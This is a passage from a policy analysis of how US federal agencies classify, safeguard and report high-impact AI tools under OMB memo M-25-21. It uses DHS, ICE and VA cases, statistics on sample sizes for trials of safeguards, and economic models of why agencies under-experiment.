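| Tool | Who called it high-impact | Who did not | Reason for the lower label |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend | One Justice Department office | Another Justice Department office | None reported |
| Tools that inform immigration and border officers | CBP, in many cases | ICE | Not the principal basis |
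| Facial recognition to check identity | ICE and CBP, for an app that agents use in the field | Homeland Security, for a visa database, from July 2026 | Not the principal basis |
| Microsoft Copilot at Oak Ridge | Energy, until April 2026 | Energy, from April 2026 | None reported |
| Software that flags loans for possible fraud | SBA's inspector general | SBA managers | None reported |
| Scoring of job applicants | ICE, January 2026 | The government's personnel office, in its advice of August 2026 | AI only supports the evaluation |

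Some of these pairs are more alike than others. An agent who photographs someone on the street and an officer who screens a visa application face different risks, so different labels for facial recognition could be reasonable. PATTERN is the clearest case of inconsistency because the tool, the department and the prisoners are the same. Brookings notes that officials have used PATTERN scores to help decide who is eligible for early release.

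Equal staffing would not remove this kind of difference, because two well-funded offices could still read the definition in opposite ways. Nobody would learn from either reading which mission needs which protection. OMB wrote the definition, so it could settle many of these disputes by publishing examples.

Valerie Wirtschafter, who conducted the Brookings study, calls the definition "extremely narrow". Friedler thinks it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That question would be easier to answer consistently, but it would cover many more tools, probably including ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps ICE officers pull information from warrants and criminal records. Homeland Security exempted ELITE, saying it only produces addresses. Addresses don't determine whether someone should be deported, but officers can use them to choose which homes to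 visit.

In January 2026, Homeland Security listed 46 active uses that it had exempted in this way and 51 that it accepted as high-impact. If OMB's combined inventory still included all 46, the department made about two-fifths of the government's exemptions.

The narrow reading predates M-25-21, however. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reported that under the Biden administration's rules Homeland Security first presumed that all its immigration uses of AI affected people's rights, then exempted some because a person reviewed the output. Officials thus avoided even OMB's earlier, broader presumption for those uses.

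### Staff, money and part-time officials

Langevin blames uneven safeguards mainly on capacity, and notes that 317,000 workers left the federal government in 2025. Many of the AI specialists hired under Biden were still on probation and easy to dismiss, and the administration cut whole digital teams, including Homeland Security's AI Corps. Hiring has not made up for these losses. Brookings counted 318 federal job advertisements that mentioned AI skills in 2024, but only 160 for full-time AI jobs between the start of 2025 and March 2026.

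The chief information officers of Homeland Security and the housing department also serve as Chief AI Officers, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump*, and so does the SBA's. Running an agency's computer systems is already a full-time job, which leaves these officials less time to judge waivers, pilots and determinations. The SBA shows how this could go wrong. Langevin does not compare agencies with full-time and part-time officers, though, so the effect is plausible but unmeasured.

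Agencies' procedures differ in ways that cost money. The Transportation Department has a committee that reviews AI uses for safety, rights and security, and a database that tracks determinations, waivers and plans for reducing risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission wrote in 2025 that it still planned to develop a waiver process. Procedures also vary with agency size, partly because small agencies have less AI to govern. Brookings found that agencies with more than 15,000 employees listed an average of 211 AI uses, while those with fewer than 1,000 listed five.

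Size does not explain who met the deadline. VA and Labor said they had complied, while Justice and Homeland Security, both large, had posted no updates. The FBI, part of Justice, had nine high-impact uses, including facial recognition, and had not completed the required impact assessments, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. Small agencies often had nothing to comply with because they had reported no high-impact uses.

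An agency can also have enough staff but assign them to other work. IRS officials told the inspector general that better records would probably improve their decisions about risk, but that they had not made this a priority. The agency then promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline. More money would not necessarily have changed these priorities, although a deadline with consequences might have.

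Staff shortages could weaken human oversight, one of the seven practices. Rudolf Rojas, who manages information technology at the Agriculture Department, told a conference in October 2026 that always keeping a person in the loop was "untenable" because the government no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to work with minimal privileges under continuous monitoring instead. He was not talking about decisions on benefits, and an adviser from CBP at the same event supported keeping people in the loop. Even so, an agency with too few reviewers will struggle to do more than sign off on what high-impact AI produces.

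### Poor compliance before M-25-21

Agencies also did badly under earlier rules, which in theory gave them less freedom. In December 2023 GAO reviewed the AI inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses, and three had reported none. Five of the 20 inventories were comprehensive. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data, and two of them included uses the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

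Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) produced the figures on missed mandates that Langevin cites. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, they listed 45 requirements in two executive orders and a 2020 law, and searched public sources in late 2022 for evidence that agencies had met each one. Besides the low overall rate of compliance, they found that about 88 percent of the agencies that probably had to publish plans for regulating AI had not done so. Some agencies without an inventory were demonstrably using machine learning.

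Lawrence and colleagues' method would miss anything an agency did without publishing it, so the true rate of compliance was probably higher. But many of the requirements were duties to publish, and for these a failed search is good evidence of noncompliance. The researchers blamed noncompliance on a lack of expertise, leadership and staff, and on vague mandates. They recommended that central rules state exactly which agencies and which AI they cover, and that Congress pay for more technical expertise. Three years later, part-time Chief AI Officers are an example of the first problem, and quarrels over "principal basis" are an example of the second.

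So the freedom that M-25-21 gives agencies doesn't fully explain the unevenness of 2026, much of which would probably exist under a stricter rule with the same staff. But neither of the older studies shows how well a strict rule on safeguards would work, because both mostly measured whether agencies had filed plans and lists.

### How much of the unevenness is proper

Defenders of decentralization can reply that agencies ought to differ. NASA told FedScoop that most of its AI stays in research because the safety standards for human spaceflight are extremely strict. It also said it had completed an impact assessment for every use, including those that M-25-21 does not cover. One would therefore expect NASA to have a low share of high-impact uses and a hospital system like VA to have a high one, so a single target for all agencies would make little sense.

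This reply explains a good deal, but it works less well for HHS, which FedScoop singled out because it is the government's main health department. Brookings counted 89 uses that support health and medical services at HHS and 166 at VA. But HHS has only two high-impact uses of any kind, compared with VA's 215, and one of the two is a planned system to check the identity of adults who want to sponsor migrant children. A large gap makes sense because VA doctors treat patients, while HHS mostly funds, studies and regulates health care, but this one probably also reflects how each department reads the definition of "high-impact". VA applied the label to a call-center voicebot and to a tool that detects unusual behavior on computer networks, which other agencies might well have left out.

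Such generous labeling takes staff time but does not endanger anyone. The order in which tools got their safeguards is a more serious problem for the argument from fit. By April 2026, the Labor Department reported having every required practice in place for a tool that removes personal details from records. ICE agents began using Mobile Fortify, an app that compares people's faces and fingerprints with government records, in May 2025. When Homeland Security published its inventory in January 2026, ICE had not finished the app's impact assessment or identified its possible effects. The app also had no fail-safe, and people it misidentified had no way to appeal.

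## Whether the differences can show which safeguards work

Uneven protection could still be useful if officials could learn from it. The second premise in the argument for decentralization is that differences between agencies will show which safeguards work. To find out whether an AI safeguard works, a researcher would need five things:

- a description of the safeguard, precise enough for another agency to copy
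- a measured outcome, such as the share of decisions that turn out to be wrong
- a comparison with similar cases that had no safeguard, or a different one
- a stable record of when the safeguard was in force and which version of the tool was in use
- publication, including of results that disappoint the agency

### What the inventories record

The inventories are the main public record of agencies' safeguards. The table compares these five needs with the questions in OMB's reporting instructions for 2025.

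| A trial needs | What agencies must report | What the form leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Whether each safeguard exists, usually by choosing from preset answers | How the safeguard works |
| Outcome | Expected benefits and possible impacts | Actual benefits, errors and successful appeals |
| Comparison | The date the tool went into use | The date each safeguard began, and any cases without it |
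| Stable record | A list at least once a year | The model's version, and reasons for changing or retiring an entry |
| Publication | A public file, minus anything the agency may lawfully withhold | The results of any trial |

An agency that measured a safeguard's effect would therefore have to publish the result somewhere else, where other agencies might not look.

Mobile Fortify, the app ICE agents use to identify people, shows how little the answers reveal. In January 2026 every safeguard field in ICE's entry for the app read "in progress". According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), ICE's updated answer on monitoring is that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". ICE gives no monitoring results or error rate. The app may well be safer now, but another agency couldn't tell from the entry what ICE had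 changed.

ICE may not have an error rate to report. It wrote in the January entry that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the models that match faces and fingerprints. CBP runs them, using the vendor NEC. ICE decides what its agents do with a match, but CBP is better placed to know how often the matches are wrong, so a trial of ICE's safeguards would need both agencies' records.

ELITE, the Palantir tool that helps ICE officers find addresses, should be easier to check. It gives each person's current address a confidence score, according to the news site 404 Media, and officers who visit an address will often learn whether the person lives there. But *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) found no public information on ELITE's accuracy or on how people review its output. Homeland Security does not have to report on ELITE's safeguards because it decided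 that the tool is not high-impact.

Comparisons over time are also difficult. The *Glossary* on a website that displays Homeland Security's inventories lists five stages of development for the 2024 version, including "implementation/assessment", and four for the 2025 version, including "pilot". A researcher following one tool across both years has to guess whether the two labels mean the same thing.

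### What Homeland Security changed in July 2026

In July 2026 Homeland Security posted a revised inventory and filled in most of the missing safeguard fields. But FedScoop compared it with January's version and found that some of the record had disappeared.

CBP had labeled the Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity tool high-impact and answered the questions about its safeguards. In July it downgraded the tool without giving a reason and erased the answers. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said CBP had done the work and then "deleted the evidence of it". Homeland Security did explain the downgrade of the visa database, so it could have explained the others.

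ICE reclassified its License Plate Capture and Analysis tool from deployed back to pilot, although the department had said the tool became operational in September 2025. It gave no reason for this either, and it removed every safeguard field. This removed little information, because each field had read "in progress", but the move to pilot may have freed ICE from most of the minimum practices for the tool. The entry does not show what limits, if any, the pilot has.

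These deletions probably broke no reporting rule, because OMB's questions about safeguards no longer apply once an agency changes a tool's label or stage in this way. Both OMB's form and the department's conduct are flawed. OMB could fix the form by telling agencies to keep the old answers and add the date of the change.

ICE also retired its Hurricane Score, which it had used since February 2019. The score rated people ICE monitors outside detention on a scale of one to five, with higher numbers for those who seemed more likely to disappear. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings could only guess that it had not helped in the way ICE intended. After seven years, ICE presumably knows which of these people disappeared and could compare that with their scores.

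An explanation would interest other agencies, because they could easily repeat the score's flaw. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) explains that one of the score's inputs was how closely ICE was already monitoring the person. People under closer supervision were therefore more likely to get a high score, which could then justify even closer supervision. An agency that supervises people on parole might build the same loop into its own tool.

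The revision also ended ICE's use of AI to screen résumés, which had begun only in January. Nearly all agencies hire, so a short account of what went wrong, or of why ICE no longer needed the tool, would have had many readers.

Another entry, for an assistant called AskTSA, disappeared entirely. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had used it since December 2024 to sort customers' questions. OMB tells agencies to list a discontinued use as retired for a year, but lets them remove entries that no longer belong in the inventory. Without a stated reason, people outside TSA can't tell whether the agency stopped using the assistant or only stopped listing it.

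Some changes added information. TSA's Answer Engine, a screening tool that went live on 11 June, was the only use that moved up to high-impact. The department described the tool's safeguards but wrote that an appeals process was "not applicable". Bowman disputed this because a mistake could stop someone from traveling or lead to their detention.

The best entry was ICE's for a translation service it uses in immigration interviews. ICE named the vendor and described the risks and how it addresses them, which Bowman called "what a good disclosure looks like". Another agency could learn something from the description. But ICE had been using the service since June 2025, a year before it listed it as deployed, and did not report how often the translations were wrong.

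Safeguards at Homeland Security may soon become harder to track. According to *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026), a new department policy lets the Chief AI Officer waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its bans on certain uses. OMB requires public summaries only for waivers of its own minimum practices, so if the department waived one of its additional rules, a researcher might wrongly assume it was still in force.

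### Tools missing from the public list

Comparing the published entries could also mislead if agencies leave out their riskiest tools. Mackler reports that documents from a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit by three advocacy groups show ICE running about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. Some of the unlisted tools may have been lawfully secret, or so simple that ICE did not count them as AI.

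The same records show that CBP had about 75 AI systems, 62 of them active. Its public inventory page now lists roughly 60 active systems, so CBP's gap has mostly closed. ICE's figure dates from before M-25-21, and Just Futures Law, one of the three groups, is still suing for records on newer ICE systems, including ELITE. EconoTimes reports that Homeland Security's inspector general found 66 uses across the department that officials had kept off the public list without formal justification.

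Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Just Security, 21 October) that DHS and ICE had not met even the Trump administration's minimal standards. They argued that the public cannot judge the risks and effects of particular systems from the inventory.

GAO had found in February that the January inventory contained the required information. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because GAO checked whether the information was there, not whether any system was accurate or how it affected people. An entry can be complete even if all its safeguards are unfinished. GAO's review also came before the July deletions. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford's question is more important for learning which safeguards work, since a complete set of yes-or-no answers doesn't show whether the safeguards worked.

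### How many cases a trial needs

Suppose the housing agency from the earlier example wants to do better. It thinks that a second caseworker's review would cut wrongful decisions from 2 percent to 1 percent. It sends each application at random either to the usual process or to the usual process plus the review. The number of cases it needs in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

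Here p₁ is the error rate without the review (0.02) and p₂ is the rate with it (0.01). The value 1.96 limits the chance of seeing an effect when there is none to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives the agency an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (80 percent power). The terms in square brackets measure how much the results vary by chance. The formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 cases in each group.

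The agency needs about 2,300 cases in each group because wrongful decisions are rare. With that many, it would expect about 46 errors without the review and 23 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. With only 200 cases in each group, it would expect four errors without the review and two with it, and a few chance errors could reverse the result.

| Errors without the safeguard | Errors with it | Cases needed in each group |
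|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |
| 2% | 1.5% | about 10,800 |
| 0.4% | 0.2% | about 11,700 |

To find the errors, an auditor also has to recheck all 4,600 files without knowing which group each came from. The agency can't just count the decisions that the second caseworker reverses, because the other group has no second caseworker, and it can't rely on appeals, because many people never appeal. At half an hour per file, the audit would take one person more than a year. A large department could do this for its most important tools, but an agency that makes 300 such decisions a year could not run the trial alone.

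### Why comparing two agencies is not enough

Now suppose that nobody assigns safeguards at random. The housing agency has a second caseworker review every rejection, and the disaster agency does not. Auditors check 2,300 decisions at each agency and find that 1 percent are wrong at the housing agency and 2 percent at the disaster agency. This comparison doesn't establish that the review halves the number of errors, because the agencies may differ in other ways that affect their error rates.

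The statistics only show that the gap is probably not due to chance. The disaster agency's applicants may have lost their papers in a flood, its caseworkers may be working nights, and the tool may be worse at reading emergency claims. Any of these could explain the whole gap. Checking 100,000 decisions at each agency would make it more certain that the agencies differ, but it wouldn't show why, because the comparison would still include only one agency with the review and one without it.

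Wiseman and Owen see the same problem in comparisons of states. Medical researchers want laboratory animals that are as alike as possible, they write, but the states are more like a menagerie of fifty different animals. Governments also often change four or five things at once, or adopt similar policies at different times, so that one takes effect during a boom and the other during a recession.

They also point out that a government may copy its neighbor's policy as soon as it seems to work, before anyone has enough data to be sure. This means two premises of the laboratory argument conflict. The faster agencies copy a promising safeguard (premise 4), the sooner they lose the differences that could have shown whether it works (premise 2).

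Researchers can get around some of these problems by comparing how error rates change over time. If the housing agency's error rate fell from 2 percent to 1 percent after it introduced the review, while the disaster agency's stayed at 2 percent over the same months, the review would be a more likely explanation. This method assumes that the two agencies' error rates would otherwise have followed the same trend. It also requires knowing when the review began, which OMB does not ask agencies to report.

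Researchers can also choose at random which offices get the safeguard. This suits a safeguard such as staff training, which is hard to give to some files and not others. But cases from one office tend to resemble one another, so each additional case adds less information. The study therefore needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many cases, where m is the number of cases from each office and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between offices. If each office supplies 100 cases and ρ is 1 percent, each group needs about 4,600 cases from 46 offices, instead of 2,300 cases.

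Random assignment needs someone who can tell offices what to do. Wiseman and Owen note that federalism exists partly to stop the national government from controlling states in this way, but OMB could order a trial across several agencies without running it. In Race to the Top, an education program that Wiseman and Owen treat as an experiment, the federal government enlisted states to organize the work, and school districts did most of the experimenting.

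A joint trial would also need agencies to agree on what counts as an error. Wiseman and Owen warn that governments often collect data in ways that make comparison impossible. If one agency counted only wrongful rejections and another also counted late payments, they could not pool their results.

### What happened when China experimented on purpose

Since the 1980s, China's central government has tried many policies in a few places before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. A ministry publishes guidelines and either chooses provinces or invites volunteers, and the provinces usually pick the cities or counties. This process is much closer to a designed experiment than anything in M-25-21.

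*Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) examines how well the country's policy experiments work. Wang and Yang collected 19,812 government documents from 1980 to 2020, identified 633 experiments on subjects from carbon trading to crop insurance, and compared the places that took part with those that did not.

The test sites were unusually favorable. In 80.7 percent of the experiments, they were richer on average than the other places. This bias was about as strong in simple trials as in complicated ones, so it probably doesn't arise because richer places are better at running complicated trials. Wang and Yang attribute nearly half of the bias to politics. Local leaders with better prospects of promotion took part in more experiments, and a province received 28.8 percent more of a ministry's experiments when the new minister had once worked there.

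Local officials also tried harder during an experiment. Counties spent about 5 percent more on the policy area being tested, especially when their leaders had strong career incentives. Wang and Yang found no such increase in other places when a policy went national.

The central government did not fully correct for any of this. Wang and Yang looked at counties where revenue from land sales rose during an experiment for reasons unrelated to the policy, and found that the policies tested there were significantly more likely to become national ones. Overall, 53.9 percent of the experiments led to national policies, and these policies worked much better in places that resembled the original test sites. The rest usually stopped without being openly canceled, much as the Hurricane Score ended without an explanation.

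The journal version, Wang and Yang (2025), has the same three findings: the sites were favorable, they received extra effort, and the central government did not recognize how this affected the results.

OMB could have a similar problem if it asked agencies to volunteer for trials. The volunteers would probably be well staffed, and an agency that knew others were watching might assign its best caseworkers to the review. A review that worked at VA could then fail at a small agency with no staff to spare. In China, sites that the central government assigned were more representative than those that involved volunteers. But assignment still allowed favoritism, since ministers gave the extra experiments to their old provinces mainly by assigning them directly.

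Government experiments outside China may be less biased. Wang and Yang cite research that found little of this favorable selection among the American states that lead in adopting new policies. Central control also has drawbacks. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, found that when Beijing tightened its control after 2013, local governments adapted policies less, often at an economic cost.

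China's experience shows that a central authority and hundreds of deliberate trials are not enough to establish which policies work. Evaluators also need to know how the sites came to be in a trial and what extra money or staff they had.

### How long a result would last

The Chinese experiments lasted 2.25 years on average. The soil scientists in Wiseman and Owen's main example could build on their results for decades because soil erodes in much the same way from year to year, but AI vendors now often replace their models within months.

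If the housing agency decides 400 applications a month, it would need almost a year to collect its 4,600 cases, and the vendor might replace the tool halfway through. Random assignment would keep the comparison fair, because both groups would switch on the same day. But the result would be an average over two tools, one of which the agency may no longer use. OMB's form asks for the vendor's name but not the model's version, so another agency could not tell which tool the result was about.

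A better tool also makes a safeguard less valuable. Suppose a second caseworker catches half of all wrongful decisions. If the tool and the first caseworker get 2 percent of decisions wrong, the review prevents ten errors in every 1,000 applications. If a new model cuts the error rate to 0.4 percent, the review prevents only two, at the same cost. Showing that the review still works would take about 11,700 cases in each group. The second caseworker may also catch less than half of the errors, because reviewers who rarely see a mistake could stop looking carefully.

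Some results should last longer than others. A finding that people should check every score above 80 depends on what 80 means in a particular model, so a new version could make it worthless. If a trial found that caseworkers catch more errors when they judge a file before seeing the score, that finding would probably still hold after a change of model, because it is mostly about how people behave. It would also be useful to an agency with a different vendor.

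Where results do not last, an agency could keep measuring instead of running one large trial. It could leave a small random share of its low-risk cases without the second review, have an auditor check a sample from both groups every month, and record the date whenever the vendor changes the model. M-25-21 already requires monitoring after deployment, so much of the added work would be choosing the cases at random and publishing the counts.

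## Why an agency might wait for others to experiment

An agency that kept measuring its safeguards in this way would do all the work and get only part of the benefit. Its staff would have to set cases aside, recheck them and publish the counts, and any other agency with a similar tool could then use the result without doing that work. The third premise in the argument for decentralization is that agencies still have reason to run trials and report the results. Economists and legal scholars have long doubted that states have such a reason, mainly because of this kind of free riding.

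### Whether one government or many would experiment more

Rose-Ackerman's *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) showed why politicians seeking reelection might leave a costly, risky experiment to a neighboring state. Governments that don't coordinate can also waste effort by running the same experiment twice.

Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, modeled two regional governments that each choose between a familiar policy, whose result everyone knows, and a new one that may be better or worse. Both see the results and then choose again. The new policy's effects in the two regions are correlated, so each government can learn from the other's trial. Each ignores the value of its own trial to the other, so it tends to experiment too little.

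A central government would count the benefit of an experiment to both regions, but Strumpf assumes that it must choose the same policy for both. It experiments more than the regions would if they are enough alike, and less if they are not. With more regions, the central government is more likely to experiment more than they would, partly because regions can then learn from more neighbors without experimenting themselves. When there are several new policies to try, the regions can instead experiment more. The central government can test only one policy at a time, while the regions may try different ones, since each learns more from a new trial than from repeating its neighbor's.

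In Strumpf's model, it is also possible that if one region's prospects improve so much that it is sure to experiment, the other may stop, and the total number of trials can fall. Something similar could happen if VA, which has far more high-impact AI than any other agency, became known for testing everything thoroughly.

Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, reject the assumption that a central government must treat every place alike. They cite a 2003 survey that found the British government had run well over 100 local pilot schemes in five years. In their model, candidates promise trials in particular places. Local governments usually experiment too little, for the reason Strumpf gives, but national governments usually experiment too much. With three districts, a national candidate can win by carrying two, so competition pushes candidates to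 promise risky trials in the third that benefit the other two.

Agencies don't hold elections, so this result doesn't carry over directly. But OMB answers to a president who faces voters. If the White House chose where to try out weaker safeguards, it might be tempted to try them on people whose votes it doesn't need, such as foreign nationals, who can't vote.

Ambition can also encourage local trials. *Policy Innovation in Federal Systems* (Kotsogiannis and Schwager, 2004) models two governors who both want to be president, where voters cannot see directly who is more able. New policies turn out better under able governors, so an able governor experiments to show their ability. The federation can then produce more trials than a single national government would, including some that a national leader would not think worthwhile. The paper selects one equilibrium (a set of choices that nobody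 wants to change alone) to show that this can happen, so it does not establish that ambition usually outweighs free riding.

### Two agencies and one safeguard

The models discussed so far are mostly about how many trials governments make. *Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) also covers which policies governments choose to try. Its model has two districts, which could be states or countries, but it is easy to restate for agencies.

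Suppose two agencies use AI to screen job applicants, and both could try a new way of having staff recheck the AI's rejections. One would ideally recheck 40 percent of rejections and the other 60 percent. The distance between these ideal points is h. The model has three stages:

1. Each agency picks a design, which here means the share of rejections to recheck.
2. Each decides whether to run a trial of the new method. A trial costs k and succeeds with probability p. Success adds 1 to the value of the design.
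3. Both agencies see both results, and each adopts one of the two designs. A design at distance d from an agency's ideal costs that agency c(d), which rises faster as d grows.

Let p = 0.5 and k = 0.3. An agency on its own would run the trial, because its expected gain of 0.5 exceeds the cost of 0.3. Now suppose two agencies have identical ideals, so h = 0 and either can copy the other at no cost.

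| Trials | Gain to the first agency | Gain to the second agency | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One, by the first agency | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Two | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

The second trial matters only if it succeeds and the first one fails, which happens a quarter of the time. It is worth 0.25 to the agency that runs it and 0.25 to the agency that can copy it. The total of 0.5 exceeds the cost of 0.3, but the second agency would gain only 0.25 itself, so it does not run the trial, and the agencies together end up with 0.7 instead of 0.9. The model does not determine which agency goes first, and each would rather be the one that waits.

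The loss grows with the number of agencies. With 20 identical agencies and the same numbers, a second trial is still worth only 0.25 to the agency that runs it, so the agencies still run only one. Yet even a sixth trial would be worth about 0.31 to the 20 agencies together, slightly more than it costs.

On shared tasks such as hiring, each agency has the most reason to wait for others to experiment, because one agency's result would help the most others.

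### Moving apart when they should move together

When the agencies' ideals differ, copying has a price. An agency that adopts the other's design gets a method that works but rechecks too many or too few rejections. Callander and Harstad first work out which designs would give the two agencies the largest joint gain. Let a be the distance each agency moves from its own ideal toward the other's. If h is small enough for copying to be worthwhile, the best a satisfies:

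c′(a) / [c′(h − a) + c′(a)] = p(1 − p)

Here c′ is the marginal cost, the extra cost of a little more distance. The right-hand side is the probability that a given agency's trial succeeds while the other's fails, which is the only case in which the other agency copies it. At p = 0.5 this is 25 percent. In those cases, a design closer to the middle saves the copying agency c′(h − a). An agency bears the extra cost c′(a) whenever it keeps its own design, which happens 75 percent of the time at p = 0.5. The best designs balance the saving against the extra cost, each weighted by how often it occurs.

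If loss rises with the square of distance, the condition simplifies to a = p(1 − p)h, so at p = 0.5 each agency moves a quarter of the way toward the other. One agency would test rechecking 45 percent of rejections instead of 40, and the other would test 55 percent instead of 60.

Agencies that look after only themselves would not do this. Moving toward the middle costs an agency something and mostly benefits the other one. It also makes copying more attractive, so the other agency may drop its own trial. In Callander and Harstad's equilibrium, similar agencies do the opposite. Each moves away from the other, past its own ideal, until copying is so unattractive that the other is just willing to run a trial. That happens when:

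c(h − a) − c(a) = [k − p(1 − p)] / p²

With the numbers above and c(d) = d², the right-hand side is 0.2. If the 20-point gap between the two agencies counts as h = 0.3, then a is about −0.18, where the minus sign means moving apart. One agency tests rechecking about 28 percent and the other about 72 percent, and each expects to gain 0.37. If both tested their ideal designs, each would gain 0.43, but either could then get about 0.46 by skipping its trial and copying the other. Neither can promise not to copy, so both end up testing designs that suit neither of them.

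The outcome changes with the distance between the agencies.

| Distance h | What the agencies do | Joint gain | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One trial | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | Two trials, both past the agency's ideal | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 0.45 | Two trials, both at the agency's ideal | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | Two trials, both at the agency's ideal | 0.58 | 0.66 |

In this example, moderately different agencies do better than identical ones. They differ enough that each wants to run its own trial, but they can still use each other's successes.

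Agencies may choose designs that don't suit others simply because they give little thought to one another, but it is hard to believe that an official would pick an awkward design just to put off another agency. Andrews (2015), in an article for Stanford's business school, quotes Callander's explanation of why states don't help one another: "We just don't care that much about each other." A state then chooses a policy that fits it perfectly over one that would be acceptable to both it and another state. Agencies could easily do the same by testing a safeguard that works only with their own software or by counting errors in a way nobody else does.

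The prediction that agencies will move apart also depends on the assumption that, in the third stage, an agency must take the other's design as is. Callander and Harstad justify this by assuming that a completely new design would cost too much. But an agency that copied a method for rechecking rejections could probably choose what share of them to recheck. The distance between designs would then no longer discourage copying, and even agencies with different ideals would face the situation in the first table, where only one trial is run although two would be better.

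### The policy tournament

Callander and Harstad propose a policy tournament as a remedy. The districts design and try their policies freely, and then the central government adopts one policy for all of them. In the model, a median voter whose exact views nobody knows in advance makes the choice. If only one trial succeeds, that policy wins. Otherwise the voter picks the design closest to their own views. The winner's only reward is keeping its own design, while the loser has to switch.

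The prospect of having to switch can make a district more eager to succeed and encourage it to choose a moderate design that the voter might like, which is also more useful to the other district. OMB could try something similar by announcing in advance that it will require the best safeguard everywhere. This might make agencies less likely to keep quiet about a good safeguard for fear that OMB will make it compulsory. The agency that ran the trial would already be using the safeguard, so the new duty would fall mainly on the others.

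The drawback is that both districts must adopt the same policy, so when both trials succeed, one has to give up a policy that works and suits it better. Callander and Harstad accept that this is always wasteful once the trials are over, and defend it only because it gives districts better incentives beforehand.

Whether the incentives improve depends on p. If the other district fails, success is worth more in a tournament, because it saves a district from adopting the other's failed policy. If the other district succeeds, success is worth less, because half the time the district must give up its own policy. The first effect is stronger only when p is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5 the two effects cancel. In the example with h = 0.3, the tournament therefore changes neither agency's trial and lowers each one's payoff by 0.05. When Callander and Harstad set p at one third and k at one quarter, the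 tournament does better only for districts less than 0.35 apart.

Callander and Harstad show that leaving districts alone is always better than a tournament when there are at least 1/p districts, where p is the chance that a trial succeeds. With 20 agencies, a tournament could help only if each trial had less than a 5 percent chance of success. A trial of a slightly better way to check an AI tool's decisions probably has a higher chance than that.

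According to Andrews, Callander's main recent example is the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, which borrowed from an earlier Massachusetts law. But the states had not agreed in advance to adopt whichever policy worked best. The case is evidence that Washington sometimes copies a successful state, but not that the prospect of being copied led Massachusetts to experiment.

Callander and Harstad also suggest that a central government may need to return an issue to lower levels of government when conditions change, because a uniform policy stops experimentation. They think this happened with American welfare policy in the 1990s. With AI, this could happen often because vendors change their models quickly.

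### Secrecy or payment

Agencies would be less tempted to free ride if copying were harder. An early draft, Callander and Harstad (2012), concluded that districts would gain from less transparency, meaning that a neighbor could capture only part of the value of a successful trial. The 2013 version qualifies this conclusion, finding that the best level of transparency rises as districts differ more and that full transparency is best when they differ enough. The abstract of the published version, Callander and Harstad (2015), does not list transparency among the findings.

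Under the 2013 formula, for two identical agencies with p = 0.5 and k = 0.3, the second trial would just become worth running if the agency that copies could capture only 80 percent of the value. The joint gain would then rise from 0.7 to 0.8. This result is a poor guide for government, because nobody could tell which safeguards work if agencies hid their results, and the people a tool affects have their own claim to know.

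A payment works better. If the copying agency paid the other agency 0.1, a third of the cost of a trial, both would run trials and the joint gain would reach the full 0.9. Callander and Harstad find that, with the right payment, leaving districts alone always beats a tournament. Strumpf instead suggests that a region that sits out while its neighbor experiments should pay the neighbor a penalty. If both regions ought to experiment and the penalty is large enough, both will, and neither has to pay.

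M-25-21 directs agencies to share code and reuse one another's assessments, but it offers no reward to the agency that did the work. Central funding for trials would be a simple substitute for such a reward, because OMB would not need to work out who had copied whom.

### What officials stand to gain and lose

All these models treat a government as a single decision-maker, usually one that cares about its residents or its votes. The people who would decide on a safeguard trial are mostly civil servants and appointees, whose own gains and losses may be quite different from the government's.

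People rarely notice when a safeguard works. If a second caseworker prevents 23 wrongful denials, the families never learn they were at risk, and nobody thanks the official who arranged the review. But if a trial delays payments or lets a bad decision through, the people it hurts may complain to Congress or a newspaper. Officials therefore have reason to care more about avoiding blame than earning credit, a habit political scientists call blame avoidance. Wiseman and Owen also list risk aversion, along with free riding, as something that discourages states from experimenting.

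In the model, a little blame can stop experimentation entirely. Suppose the officials who approve a trial lose the equivalent of 0.4 if it fails. Half of all trials fail, so the expected gain from a trial falls by 0.2, which is all an agency acting alone stood to gain. Neither agency then runs even the first trial, so there is nothing to copy. Free riding alone never causes this, because an agency still gains by going first when everyone else waits.

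Safeguard trials, even successful ones, also produce figures that are embarrassing for officials. The housing agency's auditors, for example, would expect to find about 46 wrongful decisions in the group without the extra review. An agency that runs no trial makes at least as many mistakes but has no such figure to explain.

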